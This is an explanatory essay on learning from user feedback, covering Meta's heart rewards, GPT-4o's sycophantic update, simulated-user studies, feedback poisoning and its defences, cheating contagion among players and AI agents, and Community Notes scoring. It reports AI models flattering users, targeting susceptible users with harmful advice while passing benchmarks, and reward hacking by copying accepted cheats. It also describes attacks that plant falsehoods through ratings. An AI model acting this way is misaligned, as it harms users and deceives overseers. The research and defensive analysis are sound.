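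The extra goodbyes probably added few hearts. If messages with "bye" get 200 hearts per 100,000 instead of 100, raising their share from 0.72% to 2.8% adds about two hearts per 100,000 messages, out of a total gain of 28. Most of the gain presumably came from a more cheerful tone, the change the researchers found most visible. The goodbyes were easy to notice because they were absurd, but it is harder to say how much of the cheerfulness was also reward hacking, since some users may have liked it.

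Users seldom give hearts to refusals, even when the chatbot is right to refuse, so the reward model penalised some of them. Filtering out such examples barely helped, and Meta relied on the separate safety reward instead. The reward model was also poor at telling true answers from false ones. Han and colleagues concluded that it was probably useful only for tone and style. They suggest rewarding an answer for hearts only when it already scores well on helpfulness, which should allow the chatbot to say goodbye at the end of a conversation but not in the middle.

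Meta gave users' reactions a smaller part in training the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reports on 15 generations of the model behind them. The researchers tried to predict five kinds of reaction, including hearts, thumbs and whether a user replied within ten minutes, but found the data noisy even after heavy filtering. Trained annotators' preferences remained the main reward. The researchers used two of the predictions, thumbs up and continued conversation, but only to select training examples.

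Annotators ranked answers by how engaging they were, and Meta judged each new model by how much people used it. Seven of the eight versions Meta released to the public increased usage, and the best increased a measure of depth of use by 19.4%. Annotators gave Meta cleaner data than users did, but Meta was still training the model to hold people's attention.

### The flattering version of GPT-4o

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, and four days later it began to withdraw it. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's first statement on the update, *Sycophancy in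 GPT‑4o*.

The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down. OpenAI says this signal is often useful, because a thumbs down usually means something went wrong, but it can favour agreeable answers. Together with other changes, the new reward weakened the main one, which had been limiting flattery. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately.

For example, suppose the main reward gives a candid answer 8 points and a flattering one 7, while the thumbs reward gives them 5 and 8. If the main reward has a weight of 0.8 and the thumbs reward 0.2, the candid answer wins by 7.4 to 7.2. If the weights shift to 0.7 and 0.3, the flattering answer wins by 7.3 to 7.1. The main reward still favors the candid answer, but no longer by enough to outweigh the thumbs reward.

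OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not describe an experiment that removed only the thumbs data. It also said that ChatGPT's memory of past conversations made the flattery worse in some cases. The thumbs data probably contributed, but nobody outside the company can say how much.

Before the release, some expert testers thought that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but A/B tests showed that users liked it, and OpenAI relied on those tests and released it. The A/B tests were partly based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so they were unlikely to reveal that those ratings were rewarding the wrong behaviour. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process. It has since promised to add one and to let problems of this kind block a release even when the A/B tests look good.

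In its first statement, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Real users' ratings support this diagnosis. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), several of whom work at Anthropic, analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude. They looked for those that risked leading people to hold false beliefs, make value judgements that were not their own, or act in ways that did not fit their values. In some, Claude confirmed a user's belief in a conspiracy against him. In others, it wrote romantic messages that people apparently sent word for word.

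Severe cases were rare, and even the most common type, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. But in a separate set of conversations that users rated, those with a moderate or severe risk got a thumbs up more often than average. A few people later regretted sending messages that the chatbot had drafted, and one wrote, "it wasn't me". A thumbs up given before the user sends the message can't reflect that regret.

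The study shows that real users' approval is sometimes highest in conversations where the risk to them is higher than usual, which is when training on approval would do harm. It does not show that training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings caused these conversations. People who rate answers may also differ from those who don't, and some users may sincerely want a chatbot to decide for them.

### Models that single out susceptible users

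*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested the effects of such training. The researchers could not ethically try it on real people, so other language models played the users. The chatbot was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training and behaved well in nearly all the tests at the start. The researchers repeatedly let it talk to the simulated users, collected their ratings and retrained it with KTO.

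They built four settings in which bad behaviour would win approval.

| Setting | What the simulated users approved of | What the chatbot learned |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Therapy | Support for a harmful wish, such as taking drugs or stealing | To encourage it |
| Booking | Not hearing that the booking had failed | To claim success, or to question whether the trip was a good idea |
| Advice | Answers given after they had tried something harmful and enjoyed it | To leave out the harmful consequences |
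| Politics | Agreement with their opinions | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The chatbot learned these behaviours within a few rounds of training. Gemma-2 models of up to 27 billion parameters showed similar results.

At first every simulated user rewarded the bad behaviour, which the researchers thought unrealistic for therapy, since many people value hearing hard truths. So they made 98% of the therapy users reward good advice and only 2% reward harmful encouragement. The model learned to give the 2% harmful encouragement and to treat everyone else properly. It could tell them apart by each conversation's background text, which described the susceptible users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot. Further tests showed that the model could still tell them apart when the text didn't say this explicitly.

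Only a model that distinguished between the two groups could get the highest score, because treating everyone well would have lost the approval of the 2% and treating everyone badly would have lost that of the other 98%. Cobot's players benefited from this kind of personalisation, but here it harms the people whose wishes the model follows.

Targeting also hides the harm from standard tests. After training with 2% susceptible users, the model scored the same as before on public benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity, whose questions contain no signs of a susceptible user. An auditor who could read actual conversations, which usually only the company has, would do much better. If 2% of users are susceptible, a random sample of 100 conversations has about an 87% chance of including at least one with a susceptible user.

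Williams and colleagues tried two kinds of remedy, one of which was to mix ordinary safety examples into each round of training. Even when these made up 75% of the data, the therapy model remained nearly as harmful, but its benchmark scores improved. A developer relying on the benchmarks would have thought the remedy had worked.

The researchers also had a second model, GPT-4o-mini, read the conversations and remove harmful ones before training. They tried a general instruction, a list of principles and a five-point scale of harm, and also used the rejected answers as negative examples. These filters often reduced the harm, but none worked best in every setting. In the booking setting, the filter stopped the chatbot from claiming that failed bookings had gone through, but the chatbot then learned to talk users out of the trip, which the filter did not flag as harmful. In the therapy and politics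 settings, the filter removed the blatant cases, but the chatbot learned the same behaviour from borderline ones that got through.

The researchers also had the trained models write out their reasoning before answering. The models nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user, so a developer could not count on finding an admission of manipulation in the reasoning.

The main weakness of this work is that the researchers decided what the simulated users would approve of. But the 2% result needs only a small group of real people who reward bad advice, and Sharma and colleagues' data make it plausible that such a group exists. The simulated users also rated everything, while real users rarely react. If a chatbot sends a million messages a day and 2% of them go to susceptible users who give hearts at Meta's average rate, it collects about 20 hearts a day from those users, or 7,300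 a year. Twenty hearts are a weak training signal, but 7,300 may not be, and the largest services send far more than a million messages a day.

Williams and colleagues argue that paid annotators are safer judges than users in one respect. A model normally knows nothing about the annotator who will rate its answer, so it can exploit only weaknesses that annotators share. Models do find such weaknesses, and Williams and colleagues cite a study by Wen and colleagues in which training on human feedback led models to mislead annotators about factual and coding questions.

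### Helpers and trolls

Users deliberately misused chatbots long before developers trained them on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In March 2016, Microsoft released a Twitter chatbot called Tay that imitated how young Americans talk. Tay began posting racist messages, and Microsoft shut it down within 24 hours. BBC's *Tay* attributed its behavior to "nurture, not nature", and people still cite the case as proof that a crowd can corrupt a machine that learns from it.

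Tay is weak evidence that users can train a chatbot to be offensive. According to The Hacker News' *Microsoft says It's Deeply Sorry for Racist and Offensive Tweets* (2016), users reportedly produced some of the worst posts by asking Tay to repeat what they had written. Microsoft blamed a coordinated attack that exploited a vulnerability, which it did not describe. Making a chatbot repeat a slur is less like training it than like using Mr. Bungle's voodoo doll, which made other players' characters appear to do things those players had not written. Tay also produced some offensive replies itself, but it is unclear whether it had learned them from that day's users.

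Meta's researchers studied the question more systematically with BlenderBot 3, a chatbot they opened to adults in the United States in August 2022. They wanted it to keep learning from its users in successive large batches rather than continuously (*BlenderBot 3*, 2022). Users could give each message a thumbs up or down and choose a reason for a thumbs down.

About 30% of BlenderBot's users tried to trip it up or sent it toxic messages, according to Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*. Crowdworkers who checked the ratings still agreed with 81% of the thumbs up given in hostile conversations, compared with 92% in ordinary ones. Someone who insults a chatbot may still rate its answers sincerely, so a developer who discards all feedback from rude users loses some useful ratings.

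Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022) looked for a better filter in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*. They invented several types of troll and mixed each type with an equal number of honest helpers. They trained a small classifier on only 200 examples, about ten per user, to recognise unsafe messages. Its error rate was 4% with honest data alone and 31% when half of the users were trolls who reversed 80% of their labels.

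To filter the data, the researchers first split it into parts. For each part, they trained a model on the rest and counted how often its predictions disagreed with the users' labels. Removing only the labels that disagreed cut the error rate to 19%. The best method also removed everything from users whose labels disagreed too often, and cut it to 12%. A perfect filter would have reached 8%. Trolls tend to repeat themselves, so a user's whole record is more informative than any single label.

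But the filter increased errors against "gaslight trolls", who submitted only subtle abuse and labelled all of it safe. The error rate was 21% with standard training and 28% with the method that had worked best against ordinary trolls. The data included no correctly labelled examples of such abuse to contradict the trolls' labels.

This method also can't tell a troll from an honest person with unusual views, because it treats disagreement with the rest of the data as a sign of bad faith. If most raters found a dialect rude and its few speakers kept marking it as acceptable, the filter might remove the speakers as trolls. A faction that supplied most of the labels could even get honest users removed this way.

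Filtering by user helped only slightly on BlenderBot's real feedback. A reward model trained on 94,428 thumbs ratings from users agreed with crowdworkers 80.7% of the time, and filtering raised this to 82.0%. A model trained on 22,928 labels from crowdworkers reached 88.8%, and combining the two sources gave 89.2%. The test favoured the crowdworkers' labels because it measured agreement with other crowdworkers. Crowdworkers had approved of nearly half of the messages that users had marked as inappropriate, perhaps because some of those users had different standards.

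### Planting falsehoods with ratings

The trolls in Ju and colleagues' benchmark made a classifier worse overall. Hillel and colleagues ask whether one ordinary user could teach a chatbot a specific falsehood. They imagine an attacker who can type messages and rate the answers but can't write an answer or touch the training data. The attacker therefore has to get the model to produce the falsehood some of the time, and then approve the answer whenever it does.

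The researchers tested this on two open models with about 7 billion parameters, Zephyr-7B-beta and Qwen 2.5-7B, and report mainly on Zephyr. In the standard test, 200 of the 2,000 training examples came from the attacker and the rest from an ordinary set of ratings. They first gave the attacker direct access to the training data to see how much damage was possible. After training, the model chose a false description of an invented animal in 97% of two-option questions and repeated it in 93% of open-ended answers.

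With ratings alone, the attack raised the share of wrong choices from 5% to between 51% and 65%, depending on the version. For false financial news, the share rose from 34% to about 81%. The model's score on a short test of general ability hardly changed, so a company that tested only general ability would miss the attack.

Most of these results come from questions that made the model choose between two statements. When the researchers asked open-ended questions, as real users do, the model almost always reverted to what it had learned before. Even after an attacker had supplied half of 10,000 examples, it repeated the falsehood in only 16% of answers. Computer code was an exception, since after the researchers rewarded a common insecure habit, a model given standard training used it in 60% of its solutions to open-ended tasks. They suggest that it is easier to make a model favor something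 it can already do than to make it contradict what it has learned.

The number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the data. With 100 poisoned ratings among 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the false news 73% of the time. The ordinary ratings were mostly about other subjects, so nearly all the ratings that bore on the false news were poisoned. In an EVE-style election, where every vote counts in the same contest, 100 votes out of 10,100 would fall far short of the 919 needed to be sure of one of ten seats.

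A large user base therefore protects a chatbot best on subjects that many people ask about and rate. An attacker could have more influence on its answers about a small company's product or an obscure medicine, because there may be no honest ratings of those answers.

The attack might not work as well on a commercial chatbot. The researchers trained only small models. They used GPT-5 only to check that a stronger model could also be led to produce the false answers, which it did in 43% of attempts. When they replaced KTO with DPO, the effect was much weaker, at 11% in two-option questions and 5% in open-ended ones, although they describe the results as comparable. A company could also notice 200 ratings on one subject from a single account, or limit how much one account can influence training. An attacker with many accounts could get around that, as on LambdaMOO. Companies do not disclose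 how well they filter such feedback.

*Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) points to another obstacle for attackers. If they can only reverse preferences in a fixed dataset, the effect on the trained model is indirect and hard to predict. They may therefore need to experiment first, which is easier with an open model than with a company's private one.

### Checking feedback against something else

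Several defences from 2026 compare feedback with something the person giving it does not control. *Defending Against Dormant Poisoning Attacks Across Language and Multimodal Agents* (2026) uses the model's behaviour at release. Before any further training, the developer records how the model refuses harmful requests. The defence then checks whether an update makes those refusals less likely or makes the model start refusing ordinary requests.

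The defence always compares the updated model with the released model, not with the previous update. Suppose each of 30 updates lowers the chance of a refusal by one percentage point. Comparing each version with the last would show 30 negligible changes, while comparing the final version with the original would show a fall of 30 points. However, a fixed reference also preserves the original's mistakes. If the released model wrongly refuses to discuss some medical topic, the defence will treat the correction as damage. It also protects only the behaviour that the developer thought to record, so it would not detect a false belief about an invented animal.

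Some chatbots adapt to a user through stored memories instead of retraining, and an attacker may insert a false memory. *CAPTURE* (2026) presents a method meant to distinguish such attacks from real changes in what the user wants. A simpler check of the memory's source works better when the false memory arrives through an untrusted channel, such as a web page, but it loses that advantage when the attacker and the user write the same kind of sentence. The paper also argues for keeping safety constraints where no user can revise them, as Isbell did when he wrote Cobot's privacy rules by hand.

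*Learning through Discernment* (2026) recommends trusting a user's verdict only when the user can check the result. This would deal with the failed bookings in Williams and colleagues' experiment, since a traveller who cannot see the booking system cannot check whether a booking worked. The paper also advises ignoring unclear reactions and adding verified outcomes where they exist. People who have given up on a chatbot may still thank it politely, but they won't buy what it recommended. A returned item or cancelled booking can also correct an earlier, mistaken thumbs up. The approach has not yet been shown to work on real users' reactions, and many conversations, including most of those about people's feelings, have no outcome that a company could verify.

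Researchers still test against fairly mild attackers. In *Agent Learning from Single-Feedback Deployment Experience* (2026), simulated users gave misleading comments on 20%, 50% or 80% of tasks, but the experiment did not alter their numerical scores, which a determined attacker would also falsify.

### A learner that influences its judges

BlenderBot's trolls behaved much like griefers. They repeatedly tried to spoil something for other people, and they could be identified from their records. The attack that Hillel and colleagues describe is more like the area-spell trick in Ultima Online, where the record was accurate but left out why the events happened. The chatbot did write the answer, and the user did approve of it. But unlike the mage, who knew at once that someone had robbed him, a programmer who receives insecure code from a poisoned chatbot probably never finds out that a stranger's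 ratings caused it.

Flattery has only a partial counterpart in online worlds. Mr. Bungle tried to talk his way out of punishment, and candidates for EVE's council campaign for votes. VACnet also influenced its own training labels by choosing which cases its jurors saw. But Bungle had to give the same defence to everyone in the room, and they could discuss it afterwards. A chatbot can adapt its answer to each of its millions of users, who usually see only their own conversations. The GPT-4o update flattered so many people that the problem was plain within days, but if it had flattered only 2% of users, the rest would have had no reason to complain.

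Repeated training on ratings adjusts a chatbot's manner to please whoever was lenient the last time, even if nobody intends it. No computer adjusted Bungle's next character in this way. The people who rate the chatbot may change too. If it encourages someone's belief in a conspiracy, that person will rate later responses as a believer, and the developer will train the next version on those ratings.

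There is little evidence so far on this last step. Williams and colleagues call what they observed "feedback gaming", and distinguish it from lasting changes in what people want. The model could exploit weaknesses in their simulated users, but those weaknesses did not grow from one round of training to the next. Sharma and colleagues found that risky conversations became more common in users' feedback between late 2024 and late 2025. They could not tell whether the chatbot or its users had changed, or whether different people had started rating it.

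A developer could learn more by asking users to rate the same answer again weeks later, and by having people who have never used the chatbot rate it too. A traveller who gave a thumbs up for a booking that didn't exist would withdraw it after finding out at the airport. But someone whom the chatbot had gradually persuaded to distrust his family might give the same thumbs up again, and the developer would learn of the problem only from the outsiders' ratings.

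## How cheating and conventions spread among players and AI agents

People change what others will tolerate, and a chatbot may change its users in a similar way. Players learn from one another what they can get away with, as do AI agents that can read one another's work. Anyone who trains a system on continuing feedback from a crowd therefore has to decide whether and how fast the system should follow when the crowd changes.

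### Cheaters and their friends

Steam is Valve's store for computer games and also a social network where players list their friends. When Valve's anti-cheat system catches a player cheating, it bars them from that game on most servers and puts a permanent notice on their public profile. *Cheaters in the Steam Community Gaming Social Network* (Blackburn, Simha and colleagues, 2011) examined about 12.5 million accounts collected in spring 2011, of which 720,469 carried the notice. Cheaters had about as many friends as other players, but more of those friends were cheaters. Nearly 70% of honest players had no banned friends. Among cheaters, 70% had friends lists made up of at least 10% cheaters, and about 15% had lists made up of more than half cheaters.

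To see whether cheating spread, the researchers divided the bans into 180-day periods. Players banned in one period tended to have more previously banned friends than a random sample of honest players did. But the researchers knew only that each ban had happened on or before a certain date, and most bans were first discovered in their own survey. They also used a list of friends from 2011, so some cheaters may have become friends after their bans.

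Even perfect dates would leave the harder problem of telling whether friends copy each other or act alike because they share a trait. Shalizi and Thomas (2010) illustrate this in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies* with two friends, Ian and Joey. If Joey jumps off a bridge and Ian follows, Ian may be copying him. But they may also have become friends because they both loved roller coasters, and a taste for thrills would make each of them jump anyway. Shalizi and Thomas prove that if an unrecorded trait affects both friendship and behaviour, observation alone cannot separate copying from the effect of the trait without strong assumptions.

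Suppose 10% of players are inclined to cheat, each with an independent 20% chance of doing so in any half-year, and the rest never cheat. Suppose also that 40% of an inclined player's friends are inclined to cheat. Someone whose friend cheated in the last half-year then has an 8% chance of cheating in this one, compared with 2% for players in general, even though no player has influenced another. Banning a cheat would therefore not make his friends any less likely to cheat.

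### Strangers in the same match

Matches between strangers are a better test of whether cheating spreads, because many games choose a player's opponents at random. *Bad Apples Spoil the Fun* (Zuo, Gandy and colleagues, 2016) used 32 days of records from 26 games to see who had played with whom. Players who had met three cheaters Valve had not yet caught were at least 11.8 times as likely to turn out to be cheaters as players who had met none. The researchers call their estimate of influence an upper bound because they assumed that everyone in a match noticed the cheating.

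People who play a lot meet more cheaters, and they may also be more likely to cheat for other reasons. Kim and Tsvetkova designed the study in *Cheating in online gaming spreads through observation and victimization* (2020) to account for this. Their data covered 1.15 million matches of PlayerUnknown's Battlegrounds, a shooting game for up to 100 players, from a South Korean server in March 2019. The operator banned 6,161 of the almost two million players for cheating.

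Kim and Tsvetkova counted players who began cheating within seven days of watching cheaters or being killed by them. They then shuffled the players' identities within each match 1,000 times, keeping teams together and cheaters separate from everyone else. Each shuffled version had the same matches and killings, but different people as witnesses and victims. If the real count was higher than nearly all the shuffled counts, chance and playing habits could not easily explain it.

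Neither watching cheaters nor being killed by them passed this test on its own. The clearest link was among players who had experienced both, at least twice each. The method cannot estimate the effect's size, but the researchers think it was weak, since only 0.3% of players received bans. They also had to guess when people began to cheat, and for about 70% of the cheaters assumed it was two days before the ban.

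Kim and Tsvetkova suggest that players learn that cheating works by watching others do it, while victims of cheating become angry enough to take it out on someone else. If so, a player may start cheating without approving of it. A system that inferred norms from what players do would treat each new cheater as approving of cheating, even one who cheated out of anger at other cheaters.

### How large a minority has to be

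Researchers can avoid the problem that friends tend to be alike by creating the group themselves. For *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (2018), Centola, Becker and colleagues recruited 194 people online and put them into ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, people in random pairs saw a picture of a face and typed a name for it. They earned money if the names matched and lost money if they did not. Every group soon settled on one name. The researchers then added confederates who always typed the same alternative name.

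In the five groups where confederates made up 21% or less, an average of only 6% of the other people used the new name at the end, but in the five where confederates made up 25 to 31%, most of the others switched to it. In one case, a single extra confederate made the difference between failure and success.

A simple calculation shows why the change is so abrupt. Suppose each person remembers their last 12 partners, picks whichever name was more common among them and tosses a coin if there is a tie. If 20% of the group always type the new name, about 1% of the others will have met it often enough to switch. That raises the new name's share to about 21%, where it stalls. If 25% always type it, about 3% of the others switch at first, which raises its share to nearly 28%. The larger share leads more people to switch, and this continues until almost everyone uses the new name.

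Centola and colleagues warn that the 25% threshold is not universal. Their model predicts a lower one when people have short memories. Nobody in the experiment cared what the face was called, so people who believe that cheating is wrong may hold out longer than the participants did.

The threshold varied much more when language models played a similar game. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025), paired copies of the same model each chose a letter and earned points for matching. The models, such as Llama 3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old. The committed minority needed to flip a convention ranged from 2% (one agent among 48) to 67%, depending on the model and the letter. Groups of Llama 3.1 agents abandoned one letter without any committed minority.

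This happened because groups had preferences that single agents lacked. A Llama 3.1 agent with no memory of earlier rounds chose M over Q 51% of the time. By the third round, after agents had had different successes and failures, they chose M 56% of the time on average, and later rounds strengthened the preference. A developer who tested one copy at a time would not have predicted the group's preference.

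### Agents that see a teammate's cheat

Cheating differs from choosing a letter because it breaks a rule. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents and fixed the design and analysis of each in advance. Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that no correct solution could pass. The instructions told agents not to write code aimed at particular tests, and to stop and explain if they could not finish the task. An agent could act honestly by failing the test or reporting it, or cheat by writing code that produced the wrong answer the test expected.

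Agents in teams could read a record of the code their teammates had submitted, with a label showing whether the system had accepted it. The table gives some results for OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna, which Vaid used in most of the experiments.

| What the agent could see | Agents that cheated |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing, working alone | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's accepted cheat | 94% |
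| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| A cheat judged by an AI reviewer, which rejected nearly all of them | 34% |

Some of the gap between 4% and 94% could come from the problems themselves, since a problem that tempts one agent to cheat may tempt its teammates too. But the effect also appeared when Vaid controlled the number of accepted cheats in the record. Among gpt-4.1 agents, 9% cheated when the record held no accepted cheat and 86% when it held one. For gpt-5.6-terra, the figures were 17% and 58%. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

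The record may have affected agents in two ways, by suggesting that cheating was allowed and by showing them code that worked. Agents copied the same cheat much more often when the record labelled it as accepted, which supports the first explanation. A sentence saying that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests also led 30 of 68 lone agents to cheat with no example to copy. But most agents copied even a cheat that the record labelled as rejected, which fits the second explanation. This is a problem for any community that posts its punishments publicly, because readers may learn the trick from the notice.

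Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent could see the work of six neighbours, without labels. One agent in each network cheated in every round on Vaid's instructions. On the first problem, the share of cheaters among the others grew from 11% to 30% over four rounds. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. When honest agents posted warnings, the final share of cheaters was 12%.

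When an honest teammate gave a warning in smaller teams, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat had no label, but 82% did if the system had already accepted it. Official approval outweighed a teammate's objection, which is a good reason to check work before accepting it.

It is less clear how long the habit lasts. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a second problem in the same conversation 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents that had not. The difference nearly disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes. In the large networks, all 3,055 agents obeyed the rule on the second problem. The experiments never changed the models' parameters. Training the next model on accepted work could make the cheat permanent, but Vaid did not test this.

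The effect was far stronger among the agents than among the players in South Korea. One likely reason is that players had to obtain cheating software and risked losing their accounts, while an agent found working code in its team's files and faced no penalty.

### How fast a system should learn

Suppose an AI agent in an online world estimates each week how many players approve of some behaviour, using the rule

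estimate = (1 − a) × old + a × new

where old is last week's estimate, new is the share approving in this week's votes, and a sets how quickly the agent learns. Approval has long stood at 0.2. An organised group then floods one week's vote and lifts apparent approval to 1.0. With a = 0.3, the estimate becomes 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 1.0, or 0.44. With a = 0.05, it becomes only 0.24.

Suppose players really have changed their minds, and approval stays at 1.0. After n weeks, the estimate has covered 1 − (1 − a)^n of the distance from its starting value to 1.0.

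| | a = 0.3 | a = 0.05 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Estimate after a one-week raid | 0.44 | 0.24 |
| Estimate four weeks after the raid | 0.26 | 0.23 |
| Time to cover half of a lasting change | 2 weeks | 14 weeks |

The raid's effect also fades more slowly in the slow learner, so its total effect on the estimate over all later weeks is the same for both learners. Spreading the effect over more weeks still helps if the agent changes its behaviour only when the estimate passes some level, such as 0.4. One week of raiding is then enough to change the fast learner's behaviour, while changing the slow learner's takes six weeks of continued voting.

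No value of a solves this, because a raid and a real change produce the same votes in the first week. The agent needs other information, such as whether the votes came from new accounts or whether the same people still agree a month later. The best learning speed also depends on the question. Valve could safely retrain VACnet within hours because a player either was or was not using an aimbot. Cobot's players tired of its jokes within months, so a slow learner would have kept telling jokes they no longer enjoyed.

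A developer could also have the agent learn quickly from disapproval and slowly from approval. The agent would then soon stop doing things that players said hurt them, and would be slow to start anything new. But raiders could use this to stop the agent from doing something useful.

Committed minorities make the problem worse, because they can change what everyone else does. Once the new name had taken over in Centola's groups, people who knew nothing of the researchers' plan were typing it for their own good reasons, so removing the confederates' votes would not have restored the old convention.

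### When the AI changes the preferences it learns from

The AI itself may do the engineering. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, imagine a system that can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob or leave him alone. Today Bob would rate seeing them at −100, but once they had convinced him, he would rate each further one at +100. If leaving him alone scores zero, his total rating returns to zero with the second theory and is positive from the third. A system that maximises Bob's ratings over a longer period will therefore convince him.

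Using only Bob's original ratings would avoid this, but if he already believed the theories when the developer recorded his preferences, the system would keep showing them to him and draw him back whenever he began to doubt. Asking him about his preferences again every few months might not help, because if the system has kept him convinced, he will ask for more of the same theories.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible goals for such a system and find a flaw in each. Some reward influence that the person would not have wanted. Others are too cautious to be useful. One of these lets the system act only if every version of Bob would prefer the result to inaction. Bob's two versions disagree about conspiracy theories, so the system can never show him any. That seems right, but the same rule could stop a tutor from giving a pupil a taste for difficult books. The argument is mathematical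 and does not show how often real systems change people in this way.

Later work looks for limits that allow some influence. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes capping how far a system may shift someone's preferences, both in total and in a single step, relative to how they would have developed under a baseline. The choice of baseline matters a great deal because, without a chatbot, the person might have spent the time reading conspiracy forums. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) extends the question from one person to a whole population, where tying AI closely to today's values may go badly if conditions change.

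*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) proves that people and an AI can become permanently certain of something false if each treats the other's belief as new evidence. For one AI and 100 people, this happens if each side gives the other's stated belief more than a tenth of its full weight. At exactly a tenth, 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1, so a belief passed from the AI to everyone and back returns at its original strength. Above a tenth, it gets stronger with each round. The paper does not establish how far other forces would pull people back towards the truth.

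### Telling progress from decay

Suppose 200 of the 1,000 players in an online world approve of robbing newcomers, and a year later half of all players do. Perhaps 300 people changed their minds, or perhaps nobody did and 600 of the objectors quit in disgust, leaving 200 supporters among 400 players. To tell which happened, a developer would have to follow individual players and ask those who left. Some changes may also be neither progress nor decay, because people's moral answers can vary from one occasion to the next. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) discusses this difficulty.

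Even if 300 people really changed their minds, we can't tell from their votes whether they were right to. A minority's size may help predict whether it will win, but we can't judge from its size whether it should. Opponents of slavery were once a small and committed minority, and so were many groups whose success we now regret. Centola and colleagues note that governments can use the same dynamics by paying people to comment in online discussions.

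To learn more about how a change came about, a developer can give a random group of users a version of the AI that does not learn from them. If approval rises as much in this group as among other users, the AI probably did not cause the rise, although users who talk to each other could spread the AI's influence between the groups.

It also helps to check people's reasons, as with the complaints about Twixt. Some of Vaid's agents explained that past records suggested the cheat "was deemed acceptable", but that doesn't justify it if the others were wrong to accept it. If players say that newcomers enjoy being robbed, the developer can check by asking the newcomers.

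But the developer cannot infer from current approval why the newcomers' answer should matter, or how much. If most players now think that newcomers deserve what they get, a system that learns only from those players will learn to ignore the newcomers too. The developer can call the change decay only if it believes that people's suffering counts even when the majority has stopped caring about it. That is a moral judgement, and the developer could get other moral judgements wrong, so users need a way to see when the developer has overruled them and to challenge the decision.

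## Community Notes and feedback that must win over opposing camps

When a system averages votes, an organised minority can swing the result, and a large majority can ignore everybody else. Community Notes, a fact-checking system on the social network X, tries to prevent both. Volunteers write short notes to correct misleading posts, and other volunteers rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. X shows a note to everyone only if people who usually disagree with each other agree that it is helpful. Researchers call this approach bridging. The system began as a pilot called Birdwatch in January 2021, when X was still Twitter. X publishes the system's code and ratings, so outsiders can recalculate the results, as they can with EVE's elections.

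### How the score works

Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, set out the basic model. It counts a helpful rating as 1, a somewhat helpful one as 0.5 and an unhelpful one as 0, and predicts each rating with the formula

predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

Here μ is the overall mean, which reflects how readily raters in general call notes helpful. i_u is the leniency of rater u, which is high for someone who likes nearly everything, and i_n is the general helpfulness of note n. The last two terms, f_u and f_n, are the viewpoints of the rater and the note, each a position on a line centered on zero. Their product is positive when both are on the same side of zero, which raises the predicted rating, and negative when they are on opposite sides, which lowers it.

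Nobody tells the program who belongs to which camp. It works this out from the ratings by looking for the values that make the following total as small as possible:

sum of (actual rating − predicted rating)² + 0.15 × (sum of all μ², i_u² and i_n²) + 0.03 × (sum of all f_u² and f_n²)

The first part measures the prediction errors. The other two penalise large values, and the penalty on helpfulness is five times as heavy as the one on viewpoint. If a note's support comes mostly from one side, explaining that support by a shared viewpoint therefore adds a smaller penalty than explaining it by helpfulness. Raters who judge notes alike end up close together on the line, which in practice runs roughly from the political left to the right.

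*Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026) describes the current version. X refits the model every hour to the ratings of about 1.5 million people on about 3 million notes. To be published, a note needs a helpfulness score of at least 0.40, the same threshold as in 2022, and a viewpoint score between −0.5 and 0.5. It must also pass smaller checks, such as a minimum number of helpful ratings. X locks a note's status after two weeks. Since late 2025, X has also used a second model, the Gaussian scorer, which can publish notes with fewer ratings.

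Suppose that 900 raters belong to one camp and 100 to another. Note A pleases 90% of the first camp and 10% of the second, so 820 of the 1,000 raters like it. Note B pleases 70% of both camps, or 700 raters. Averaging prefers A by 82% to 70%. For the bridging model, put the first camp at +1 on the line and the second at −1, and let the mean and the raters' leniency add up to 0.2. If we ignore the penalties, these values reproduce the ratings exactly:

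| | Helpfulness | Viewpoint | First camp's rating | Second camp's rating |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Note A | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.9 | 0.2 + 0.3 − 0.4 = 0.1 |
| Note B | 0.5 | 0 | 0.2 + 0.5 + 0 = 0.7 | 0.2 + 0.5 − 0 = 0.7 |

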